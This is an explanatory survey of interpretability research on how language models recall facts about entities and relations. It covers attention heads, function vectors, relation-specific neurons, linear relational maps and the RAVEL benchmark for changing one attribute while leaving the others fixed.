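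The third step was the least uniform. In 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's update to the last token. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent attribute. In 31 per cent of prompts, the answer was also the top word in an MLP layer's update. The balance may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models hold facts more in attention than in MLPs.

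### The relation arrives before the entity

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed the order in four newer models by patching activations at the last token. The activations came from a prompt about the language of Japan and went into a prompt about the capital of France. The model should output "Japanese" if the patch carried an answer, and "French" if it carried only the relation.

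At the layer where this worked best in each model, 79 to 86 per cent of answers, like "French", applied the new relation to the original entity, and at most 11 per cent copied the other prompt's answer. Information about the entity reached the last token 10 to 16 layers after information about the relation did. Until then, it was at the entity's own token, where patching changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases.

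In the middle layers, then, the last token's activation encodes something like a request for a country's language. The model can apply this request to whichever country the prompt names. Patching the activation changes which attribute the model looks up, but doesn't change the link between France and Paris stored in the weights.

The relation also affects which attention heads attend to the subject's name. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the relation shifted attention to the name between heads far more than changing the year did. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads carried from the name to the last token made the models fail on prompts they had answered correctly.

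These prompts also show that an entity and a relation don't always determine a single attribute. Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so an intervention on "played for" could remove several facts even if it affected only him. The name's vector is more selective. When Niwa and colleagues moved it from one year's prompt to another's, the first year's answer scored higher, the second year's scored lower, and the scores for other years' answers hardly changed.

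### Adding up the evidence

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several components in Pythia-2.8B each promote many words, and the right answer gets the largest total. This process is looser than the one the three steps suggest, in which the model looks up one attribute and outputs it.

Because the residual stream is a running total and the scores for the next word, called *logits*, are approximately a linear function of it, one can calculate how much each attention head adds to each word's score. They also split each head's contribution according to the tokens it read from. In 106 prompts covering ten relations, they found four kinds of contribution:

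- *Subject heads* read the entity's name and promote its attributes, even irrelevant ones. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
- *Relation heads* read the relation and promote many attributes that fit it, such as a range of capital cities, largely regardless of the entity.
- *Mixed heads* read both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers at the last token promote attributes that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

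Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, which leaves out the mixed heads and the MLPs:

| Contribution to the logit | Polish | Swedish | French | physics | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading "Marie Curie" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Heads reading "mother tongue" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for Curie** | **6** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Heads reading "Ingmar Bergman" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
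| Heads reading "mother tongue" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for Bergman** | 3 | **6** | 4 | 0 | 4 |

On their own, the heads that read Curie's name would produce "physics" and the heads that read the relation would produce "French". Adding their contributions makes "Polish" the most likely word, with a probability of 64 per cent if these five words are the only options.

Real models show traces of both kinds of promotion, by the relation and by the subject. When the prompt asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, Pythia ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Belgium fits only the relation, because it is a country, and Paris fits only the subject, because the tower is there.

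Suppose an experimenter tries to delete Curie's mother tongue by disabling the relation heads in the table. The model then answers "physics" for Curie and "film" for Bergman, so it no longer gives either person's mother tongue. "Polish" still gets 3 points from Curie's name, and another source of support for languages could make it the answer again.

Subtracting those 3 points instead would change Curie's answer to "French" and leave Bergman's unchanged. But subject heads promote the same attributes whatever the relation, so the 3 points probably also help the model give Curie's nationality. If recall worked purely by addition, one component would link Curie to "Polish" and another would link mother tongues to languages, but no component would hold the whole fact (Marie Curie, mother tongue, Polish).

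In actual recall, the entity and the relation don't contribute entirely separately. Mixed heads handle both together, and some subject heads attend differently depending on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues classified heads using a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary, and they didn't measure how much each mechanism matters. Their preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the entity in larger models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still includes additive mechanisms in its summary of how recall works.

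### Relations as tasks

A prompt can also convey a relation without naming it. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model has to infer that it should give capitals. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector that carries this instruction:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each attention head's output at the last token.
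2. Run it on prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that they no longer show the relation. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Select the heads with the largest effect across many tasks, ten of them in GPT-J, and add up their averages for the task of interest.

The sum is the task's *function vector*. Todd and colleagues added it to the last token about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and past tenses, counting only items that the model got right when given ten proper examples.

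| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector for capitals works on countries generally, so it can't contain the capital of any particular one. It also loses most of its effect in late layers, which suggests it triggers a computation in the layers that follow. Removing it should therefore impair the task for every country, at least while the model depends on it.

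A model may rely on different vectors for the same relation when the prompt format changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations from prompts in English, prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

They then looked for heads that gave similar outputs for the same relation, whatever the format, and summed those outputs to get what they call *concept vectors*. Few of these heads were also behind function vectors. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four in common.

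To compare the two kinds of vector, they wrote prompts that mixed examples of antonyms and French translations, then steered the model towards antonyms. For "salty", a function vector from English prompts made Llama 3.1 70B favour "sweet". A function vector from French prompts promoted pieces of French words, and one from multiple-choice questions mainly promoted an opening bracket. The concept vectors from all three kinds of prompt promoted "sweet".

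But concept vectors had smaller effects overall and did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that is already present but not introduce one. This complicates removing a relation, because its more general representation has less control over the output. Subtracting a function vector measured on ordinary prompts, however, might leave the relation working in multiple-choice questions.

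### Relation messages in diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so a name's representation can include information about a relation that comes after it, unlike in left-to-right models. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that these models combine the entity and the relation much earlier than left-to-right models do.

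In one experiment, hiding the entity's name from LLaDA-8B made it lose the answer. Restoring the first layer's attention activations from a run with the name visible recovered 24 per cent of the answer's lost probability, restoring those of the next eight MLP layers recovered 78 per cent, and restoring both recovered 94 per cent. When the name's tokens could attend only to the relation's words in the first layer, that layer's attention kept 84 per cent of its effect. The model therefore seems to add the relation to the entity's vector first, then use the combination to look up the fact.

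Guo and colleagues used another diffusion model, Dream-7B, to test these *relation messages*, the information that attention carries from the relation's words to the name. Each query named a film and asked for its director, composer, screenwriter or producer. They compared the vector at the film's name with vectors from written statements about films, and checked which of the four statements about the right film was closest.

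With the normal messages, the closest statement had the right relation 54 per cent of the time. Removing the messages reduced this to 27 per cent, near the 25 per cent expected by chance, while the vector still identified the right film every time. Removing random messages of matched strength had no such effect. When the researchers substituted messages from a query about another relation, the closest statement had that wrong relation 56 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent.

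The swap worked less well for queries that named two films and then asked for "the director of the former and the composer of the latter". The vectors already favoured the other film's relation before the swap, and its selection rate fell by 5 points afterwards. Evidently, having both relations available was not enough to bind each one to its film.

This experiment measured which written statement matched the vector, so it is only indirect evidence about the facts that Dream-7B would recall from its weights. Still, removing the relation while leaving the film identifiable separates the two more cleanly than most interventions do. The removal doesn't delete a fact, because it affects only the current query. A lookup that starts from both the entity and the relation might make it easier to edit a single fact in the weights, although different wordings of the relation produce different starting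 points.

### Disabling a relation's neurons

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of what happens when a relation's components are missing. The study covers 12 relations in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, including the relations between companies and their chief executives, people and their mothers, and stars and their constellations.

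For each relation, the researchers collected prompts that the model answered correctly and four times as many prompts about other relations. They scored every MLP neuron by how well its average output distinguished the two groups, and selected the top 3,000 of about 836,000 in the smaller model. They then set those neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts about entities absent from the search.

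Disabling the selected neurons notably reduced accuracy for most relations, while disabling 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the test used new entities, the selected neurons must respond to something that the facts share. That could partly be the type of entity, and the neurons for chief executives overlapped with neurons for companies in general. However, most of the selected neurons were specific to either a relation or a type of entity.

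The damage varied widely. Disabling just 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80 to 50 per cent, but the smaller model still got about 20 per cent of occupations right with 50,000 neurons disabled. The effect was also cumulative. Across the 12 relations, the model could still recall 103 facts with 1,000 neurons disabled that it lost with 3,000 disabled. When Liu and colleagues disabled only the additional 2,000, the model lost just 25 of those facts.

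Disabling one relation's neurons also affected accuracy on other relations. Disabling the neurons for fathers made answers about mothers less accurate, which is unsurprising because the two sets shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons. But disabling the neurons for constellations also lowered the models' accuracy on which continent a landmark is on. Sometimes accuracy improved. In the smaller model, answers about mothers became more accurate when the researchers disabled the neurons for any one of five other relations. They call this *interference*, since the disabled neurons had apparently been hindering those answers.

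The size of the overlap predicted these side effects poorly, since sets that shared many neurons did not always affect each other strongly. An experimenter therefore has to test the other relations directly.

The facts that the models still recalled after a relation was disabled were generally more common than the forgotten ones in a large public collection of training text, used as a substitute for Llama-2's undisclosed data. The difference was statistically significant only in the larger model. If the difference is real, disabling a relation affects the best-known facts least.

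Components tied to a relation serve many entities, so disabling them removes far more than one fact. Disabling the neurons tied to the chief-executive relation to stop Llama-2 from naming NVIDIA's chief executive would probably also stop it from naming those of many other companies. The model might get slightly better at naming company headquarters, as both models did in the experiment. It might also still name NVIDIA's chief executive correctly if that fact came up often enough in training.

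## Is each relation a linear map from entity to attribute?

By the middle layers of a language model, the vector at Marie Curie's name already contains many of her attributes. If a simple rule picked out the right attribute for each relation, an experimenter could find the part of the vector that holds her mother tongue and change only that part. The simplest rule would be a linear map, a single matrix that turns any person's vector into the vector for that person's mother tongue.

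### Family trees as matrices

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, built a system in which relations were linear by design. Each concept was a vector and each relation was a matrix, so multiplying Anna's vector by the matrix for "has father" should give something close to her father's vector. The system learned the vectors and matrices together from a list of known facts, adjusting them to bring each product closer to the right concept's vector than to the others.

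Linear relational embedding was designed to infer facts missing from the list. In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), Paccanaro and Hinton reported that it outperformed all previously published methods on a task about family relationships. They also used it to represent trees and lists. Matrices suit family trees because they can be chained. For example, multiplying by the "has mother" matrix and then by the "has father" matrix leads to the maternal grandfather.

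A linear map can often replace the many nonlinear layers between an entity's name and a language model's answer. This was surprising because nobody designs the model's relations to be linear.

### Extracting a map from a language model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, calculated such maps from the model itself:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", after seven completed examples of the same relation. Record *s*, the vector at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and *o*, the final-layer vector that determines the next word.
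2. Calculate the *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the rate at which each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Call it *W*.
3. Calculate the constant *b* = *o* − *Ws*.
4. Do this for eight entities, and average the matrices and the constants.

The result is a linear relational embedding with an added constant:

o ≈ βWs + b

*W* underestimates how far *o* moves because transformers rescale their vectors between layers, and the scaling factor β corrects for this. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted one. They used β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J (2021), their main model.

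They judged each map in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of new entities for which the map gives the same first token as the full model. *Causality* tests whether the map can guide an edit. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took *o′* from a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and ran the map backwards:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

They added Δs to Davis's vector and counted the edit as a success if the model's top answer became "guitar". W† is an approximate inverse of *W* that keeps only the directions in which *W* has its largest effects, because an exact inverse would amplify noise in the rest. The best number of directions ranged from 17 to 243 of GPT-J's 4,096, depending on the relation.

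### A relation in two dimensions

Here is an invented example with β = 1. Let France's vector be (1, 1), and let *o* consist of two scores, one for Paris and one for Tokyo. Asked for France's capital, the model gives (5, 1). Raising France's first number slightly raises the Paris score twice as fast and lowers the Tokyo score twice as fast, while changing the second number does nothing. *W* therefore has the rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and

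b = (5, 1) − (2, −2) = (3, 3)

For Japan, at (−1, −1), the map gives (−2, 2) + (3, 3) = (1, 5), so it correctly predicts Tokyo.

To make Tokyo the capital of France, the scores must change by (−4, 4). The smallest change to France's vector that does this is (−2, 0), which moves the vector to (−1, 1). To delete the capital, we would instead set the vector's first number to zero. The map then returns only the constant, (3, 3), which gives both cities the same score.

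The effect on the model's answer about France's language depends on which direction encodes language. Suppose the model answers "French" when the dot product of the entity's vector with that direction is positive, and "Japanese" when it is negative.

| Language direction | Overlap with capital direction | Before | Capital replaced | Capital deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
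| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

With no overlap, both edits leave the language alone. In the last row, giving France a new capital also makes its language Japanese.

If *W* had used both numbers independently, running it backwards would have made France's vector identical to Japan's and changed every other fact about France too. A high causality score doesn't rule this out, because the score depends only on the answer for the edited relation. Hernandez and colleagues used replacement of the whole vector as their upper bound, and their edits came close to it for the relations they plotted across layers.

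### Which relations work

They assembled 47 relations and tested each map only on facts that the model got right. Averaging their GPT-J results by type of relation gives:

| Type | Example | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Country and capital | 48% | 72% |
| Common sense | Fruit and colour | 64% | 88% |
| Linguistic | Verb and past tense | 78% | 92% |
| Bias | Occupation and gender | 83% | 98% |

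The high scores for bias relations are partly due to the small number of possible answers, only two for gender. Scores for factual relations vary widely. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, although they chose the settings for each relation using the same entities they scored.

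| Relation | GPT-J, faithfulness | GPT-J, causality | OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete's sport | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Person's native language | 65% | 87% | 92% |
| Country's currency | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Landmark's country | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Person's mother | 14% | 39% | 7% |
| Person's father | 7% | 28% | 7% |
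| Company's chief executive | 6% | 31% | 5% |

Hernandez and colleagues left out the facts that GPT-J got wrong, so the models can recall the facts in the bottom rows. The linear map failed most clearly on relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't encode so many possible names linearly at a single layer and retrieves them in some more complicated way.

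Scoring only the first token can also make a map look better than it is. In Rohweder and colleagues' test, the model's answer for a person's university began with "University" in 54 of 91 cases, so a map could score well by producing that word for nearly everyone.

### Failures of the map and failures of the method

A Jacobian from eight examples may miss linear structure that a trained probe would find. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the sentence's vector alone. For the sentence's tense, the probes agreed closely with both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, while maps made with Hernandez and colleagues' method failed on both. Agreement also depended on the model. For the sentence's language, it was 0.98 out of 1 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma.

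These questions had between two and 20 possible answers, so they don't show that a better method would work for relations like "mother". In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each relation to turn an entity's vector into the vector that the model uses to output the answer's first token. They tested three models on facts from Wikipedia that the models knew. The probes ranked the right token first in the entire vocabulary 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always giving the most common answer. They worked best about three-quarters of the way through each network.

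Linear structure is therefore more widespread than the Jacobian maps suggest. But Ravfogel and colleagues didn't intervene on these models, so they didn't show that the models use this structure.

Theory gives some reason to think that linearity doesn't depend on one model's particular weights. *All or None* (2024) shows that, under suitable conditions, a relation is linear either in all models that assign the same probabilities to the next word or in none of them. Real models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so this doesn't guarantee that a linear map found in one model will exist in another.

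### Common facts have better maps

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked the differences between relations to training data. They counted how often the entity and attribute of each fact appeared together in the OLMo models' training text, then averaged the counts for each relation. These averages had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the entity alone and 0.59 for the attribute alone.

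Causality was consistently above 90 per cent once the average co-occurrence count passed a threshold of roughly 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter how early in training a relation reached the threshold. A model that knows a relation usually has a good map for it, but stars and their constellations were an exception. OLMo-7B got 84 per cent of them right, but causality was only 44 per cent, and a star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average.

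This matters for removing facts from a model because people may have the most reason to delete facts about private individuals, and those facts are rare in training data. A model can store such a fact without having a reliable linear map for it.

Rohweder and colleagues argue that linearity depends largely on which attributes are already prominent in the entity's vector before the prompt specifies a relation. They gave OLMo-3-7B prompts such as "France is known for" and used Jacobians from other countries to convert France's vector into a score for every word. They then checked how highly this *entity lens* ranked the model's answers to questions about France. The lens had no information about the relations, but its rankings predicted which of 28 relations would have faithful linear maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The frequency with which entity and attribute appeared together in the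 training data was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.46.

The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models and varied with the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers added a line break at the start of the prompt. The lens was much worse at predicting which individual facts would fit a relation's map, with a median correlation of 0.24 across relations. Names were part of the problem. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" near the top, apparently because the model associated his surname with the rabbi Henry Sobel.

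### Do different relations have different maps?

Giving each of 47 relations its own linear map in GPT-J would take 47 large matrices, or about 788 million numbers in total. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) replaced all of these matrices with a shared structure of fewer than a million numbers. This structure has the same form as the three-way tensor product for relational facts.

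The small structure reproduced the facts more accurately than the 47 separate maps, but the comparison favours it because Christ and colleagues trained it on the correct answers, whereas each separate map came from eight examples. In 34 of the 47 relations, it did at least as well on facts left out of training as always giving the most common answer. The compression shows that the maps have a lot in common, but the small structure doesn't always capture individual facts.

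To find out what the maps share, the researchers applied each one to the entities of every other relation. Most maps in the original collection worked best on their own relation and poorly elsewhere. There were also clear groups, which became easier to see in a larger collection of 79 relations designed to include more similar ones:

- **Country.** Maps that link landmarks, cities and languages to countries worked on one another's entities.
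- **Gender.** Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with scores of around 65 per cent. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the map made for them.
- **Opposites.** Maps for the antonyms of adjectives and nouns formed another group.
- **Copying.** Some maps repeated part of the input, so a map for companies that make computer chips also worked for mathematicians with theorems named after them.

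Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as country-of-X, rather than specific relations. They found the same groups in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The evidence is stronger for countries than for gender, where a score of 65 per cent is less impressive because there are only two possible answers. The map from a word to its first letter also worked for superlatives, but this overlap came from scoring only the first token, which many superlatives share with the original adjective.

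Relations with similar descriptions didn't always have similar maps. Relations about gender split into one group for people's names and another for roles, and relations about age had nothing in common. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a relation's name which other relations an edit might affect.

### Two relations of the same entity

A map that works for both landmarks and cities doesn't directly prevent a selective edit, because editing the Eiffel Tower's vector doesn't change Paris's vector. An edit can fail to be selective when two relations of one entity depend on the same directions. Rohweder and colleagues tested something close to this by taking maps apart and recombining them.

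Each map has an *entity term*, βWs, and a constant that is the same for every entity. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, showed that the constant matters more for some relations than for others. For relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, the entity term alone reached 90 per cent faithfulness in GPT-J, and adding the constant raised this only to 95 per cent. For other relations, adding the constant raised faithfulness from 40 to 61 per cent.

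Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Australia. They combined the constant from the capital map with the entity term from the largest-city map, and vice versa. They did the same with 24 athletes, using the maps for sport and playing position. For each combination, the table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that supplied the constant.

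| Constant from | Own entity term | Other relation's entity term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The capital map still output 12 capitals when it used the largest-city entity term. That term must therefore also contain information about the capital, and the constant largely determines which city ranks first. This resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues described.

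Even the entity term for a country's currency preserved six of the 12 correct capitals and five of the 12 correct largest cities. The samples are small, though, and the capital map got only 12 of the 22 countries right to begin with. The two matrices might also get the same information from separate copies in the country's vector. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the directions each matrix uses in that vector.

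### What linearity means for removing a fact

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a small transformer can store facts by giving each entity a vector with a separate block for every relation, while an MLP selects the block for the queried relation. The number of dimensions needed is proportional to the number of relations but grows only with the logarithm of the number of entities. In this ideal case, deleting an attribute would mean clearing one block. When they trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 entities, a linear map could recover each attribute from the entity's vector, and swapping one attribute mostly left the others stable.

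They also tested what happens when there are few dimensions for the number of relations. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall. With 24 to 48 relations, between 78 and 84 per cent of the errors gave an attribute of the right entity but for the wrong relation. Overlapping directions therefore cause the kind of confusion that would make an edit to one relation change others.

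Language models have thousands of dimensions, but they also represent far more than 16 relations, and real facts are correlated. People born in Poland usually speak Polish, so a model can use fewer dimensions by encoding nationality and mother tongue partly in the same directions. The property maps that Christ and colleagues found are what one would expect from this kind of sharing.

A relation's map is more convincing as a way to check whether a fact has been removed than as a way to remove it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. The model's top answer was right only 2 per cent of the time, but the map applied to its vector for "England" gave the right answer 54 per cent of the time. A map could similarly reveal that a supposedly deleted fact is still in an entity's vector, if the vector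 encodes it linearly.

To delete a fact with a map, an experimenter would clear the directions that the map uses in one entity's vector. Like any edit to activations, this would last for only one text. Overlaps between maps could also make it hard to delete one fact without damaging another. Suppose the mother-tongue map shares some directions with the nationality map. Clearing all of the mother-tongue map's directions in Marie Curie's vector could damage the model's record of her nationality. Clearing only the directions unique to the mother-tongue map would protect that record, but the shared directions could still be enough for the model to answer "Polish" when asked for her mother tongue.

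## Can one attribute of an entity be changed while the others stay fixed?

Researchers can measure the damage from such overlaps by changing one attribute of an entity and then asking the model about the rest. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes. For a city, they are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

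### Giving Paris a new continent

A model normally completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". In its main example, RAVEL replaces one part, called a *feature*, of the model's vector for Paris with the same part of its vector for Tokyo, taken from the sentence "Tokyo is a large city". If the model now answers "Asia", the feature controls the continent. RAVEL makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". If the answer changes to "Japanese", the feature carries the language too.

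The benchmark has three scores:

- *Cause* is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the other entity's value.
- *Isolation* is the share of swaps after which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- *Disentangle* is the average of Cause and Isolation.

Suppose an experimenter swaps the continent feature in 100 pairs of cities. The model gives the new continent in 80 cases, keeps the original country in 60 and keeps the original language in 90. The Cause score is then 80 per cent, the Isolation score is the average of 60 and 90 per cent, which is 75 per cent, and the Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Isolation, which is 77.5 per cent.

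A swap can get a Disentangle score of about 50 per cent without separating one attribute from the others. If it changes nothing, it gets about 0 for Cause and 100 for Isolation, which averages to 50. A swap that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also averages about 50, because the two scores are reversed.

### Finding the feature

It is hard to choose which part of the vector to swap. For example, a city vector might have only two neurons, with Europe and French counted as 1, and Asia and Japanese as −1. If the first neuron holds the sum of the continent and language values, and the second holds continent minus language, Paris is (2, 0) and Tokyo is (−2, 0).

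| Part swapped | Paris becomes | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (−2, 0) | Asia | Japanese |
| Second neuron | (2, 0) | Europe | French |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, −2) | Asia | French |

No choice of neurons changes the continent alone, but a swap along the diagonal does. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for such directions. It rotates activation space, swaps the first *k* coordinates and rotates back. In practice it learns only the *k* directions it needs, which form the rows of a matrix *W*. They have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

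h′ = h_Paris + WᵀW(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts *W* to make the patched model give Tokyo's continent. This training does not penalise *W* if the patch also changes the language. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed *multi-task DAS*, which adds training questions about the other attributes and penalises *W* when their answers change.

They compared DAS with several alternatives. A *neuron mask* learns which individual neurons to swap and, like DAS, has a multi-task version. An *adversarial probe* looks for the directions whose removal makes it hardest for a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Another method uses a classifier to pick the relevant principal components.

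A *sparse autoencoder* describes each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

h ≈ W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of *h* and penalises large values in *f*, so most features stay at zero. The dictionary had 16,384 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder learned the features from Wikipedia sentences without attribute labels, and a classifier then identified which ones to swap. Because the reconstruction is approximate, it can alter the vector even before any feature changes.

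The table gives average Disentangle scores for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The experimenters used only entities and prompts for which the model usually answered correctly.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
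| Neuron mask, multi-task | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Leaving the vector unchanged scored 50 per cent, and only the two versions of DAS did much better. On new prompts about familiar entities, ordinary linear probes predicted every attribute almost perfectly, but swapping the adversarial probe's directions was hardly better than making no change.

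### Which attributes stay entangled

The separate scores for cities show what multi-task training gains and loses. These are the results for cities that the methods had not seen in training:

| Attribute | DAS, Cause | DAS, Isolation | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
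| Time zone | 74% | 71% | 62% | 93% |
| Latitude | 63% | 53% | 48% | 91% |
| Longitude | 57% | 50% | 46% | 93% |

Ordinary DAS usually changed a city's country, but it left the other attributes intact only 30 per cent of the time. Multi-task DAS left them intact much more often but changed the country less often. In one of the worst cases, the past tense of unfamiliar verbs, it left the other attributes intact 88 per cent of the time (Isolation) but changed the target only 1 per cent of the time (Cause).

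Multi-task DAS largely separated a city's continent from its other attributes, even though a city's country determines its continent. It could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and the other supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. Ordinary DAS entangled continent and time zone with nearly everything else. Continent and time zone overlap partly because the data uses time zone names like "Asia/Shanghai", so changing the continent changes the start of the answer.

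Huang and colleagues don't establish why. Country and language may share directions because they are strongly correlated. That explanation works less well for latitude and longitude, which are only weakly correlated. But both are numbers of the same kind, so the model may use shared mechanisms to produce them.

A low Isolation score may also reflect sensible inference. If a swap changes Paris's country to Japan, a model that infers the language from the country should answer "Japanese". The benchmark counts this answer as a failure, even if the model stores the two attributes separately and only uses the country to infer the language.

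The layer at which the edit is made also matters. For a city's country, multi-task DAS had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 of 32 onward, but its Isolation score rose from 50 to 80 per cent between layers 8 and 16. An edit at layer 8 would therefore change the city's other attributes more often than the same edit at layer 16.

### Later tests of the same attributes

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeated the test on two newer models with three attributes of cities. Half of its questions are about the attribute that should change and half are about one that shouldn't, and it combines the results into a single accuracy score.

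In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) added a random subspace as a baseline. They also tested their own method, which learns a subspace much as DAS does but uses the model's own answers as training targets instead of labelled facts. The table gives accuracy at each method's best layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
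|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| Targets from the model's answers | 80% | 60% | 64% | 77% | 63% | 67% |
| Neuron mask | 71% | 65% | 58% | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72% | 56% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Whole vector | 62% | 57% | 56% | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Random subspace | 62% | 51% | 55% | 62% | 51% | 57% |

DAS still does best, but its scores are less impressive when compared with the random baseline. It beats random directions by 21 to 23 percentage points for continent and by only 13 to 16 for country and language. Mueller and colleagues also found country the hardest of the three to isolate.

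An average success rate can hide the cases in which a swap never works. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained multi-task DAS to isolate language in Llama 3.1 8B, but it succeeded on only 14.3 per cent of held-out swaps. They then linked each pair of cities whose swaps worked in both directions, and looked for groups in which nearly all the cities were linked to each other. The groups consisted almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. About 98 per cent of swaps within these groups worked, while swaps between languages mostly failed.

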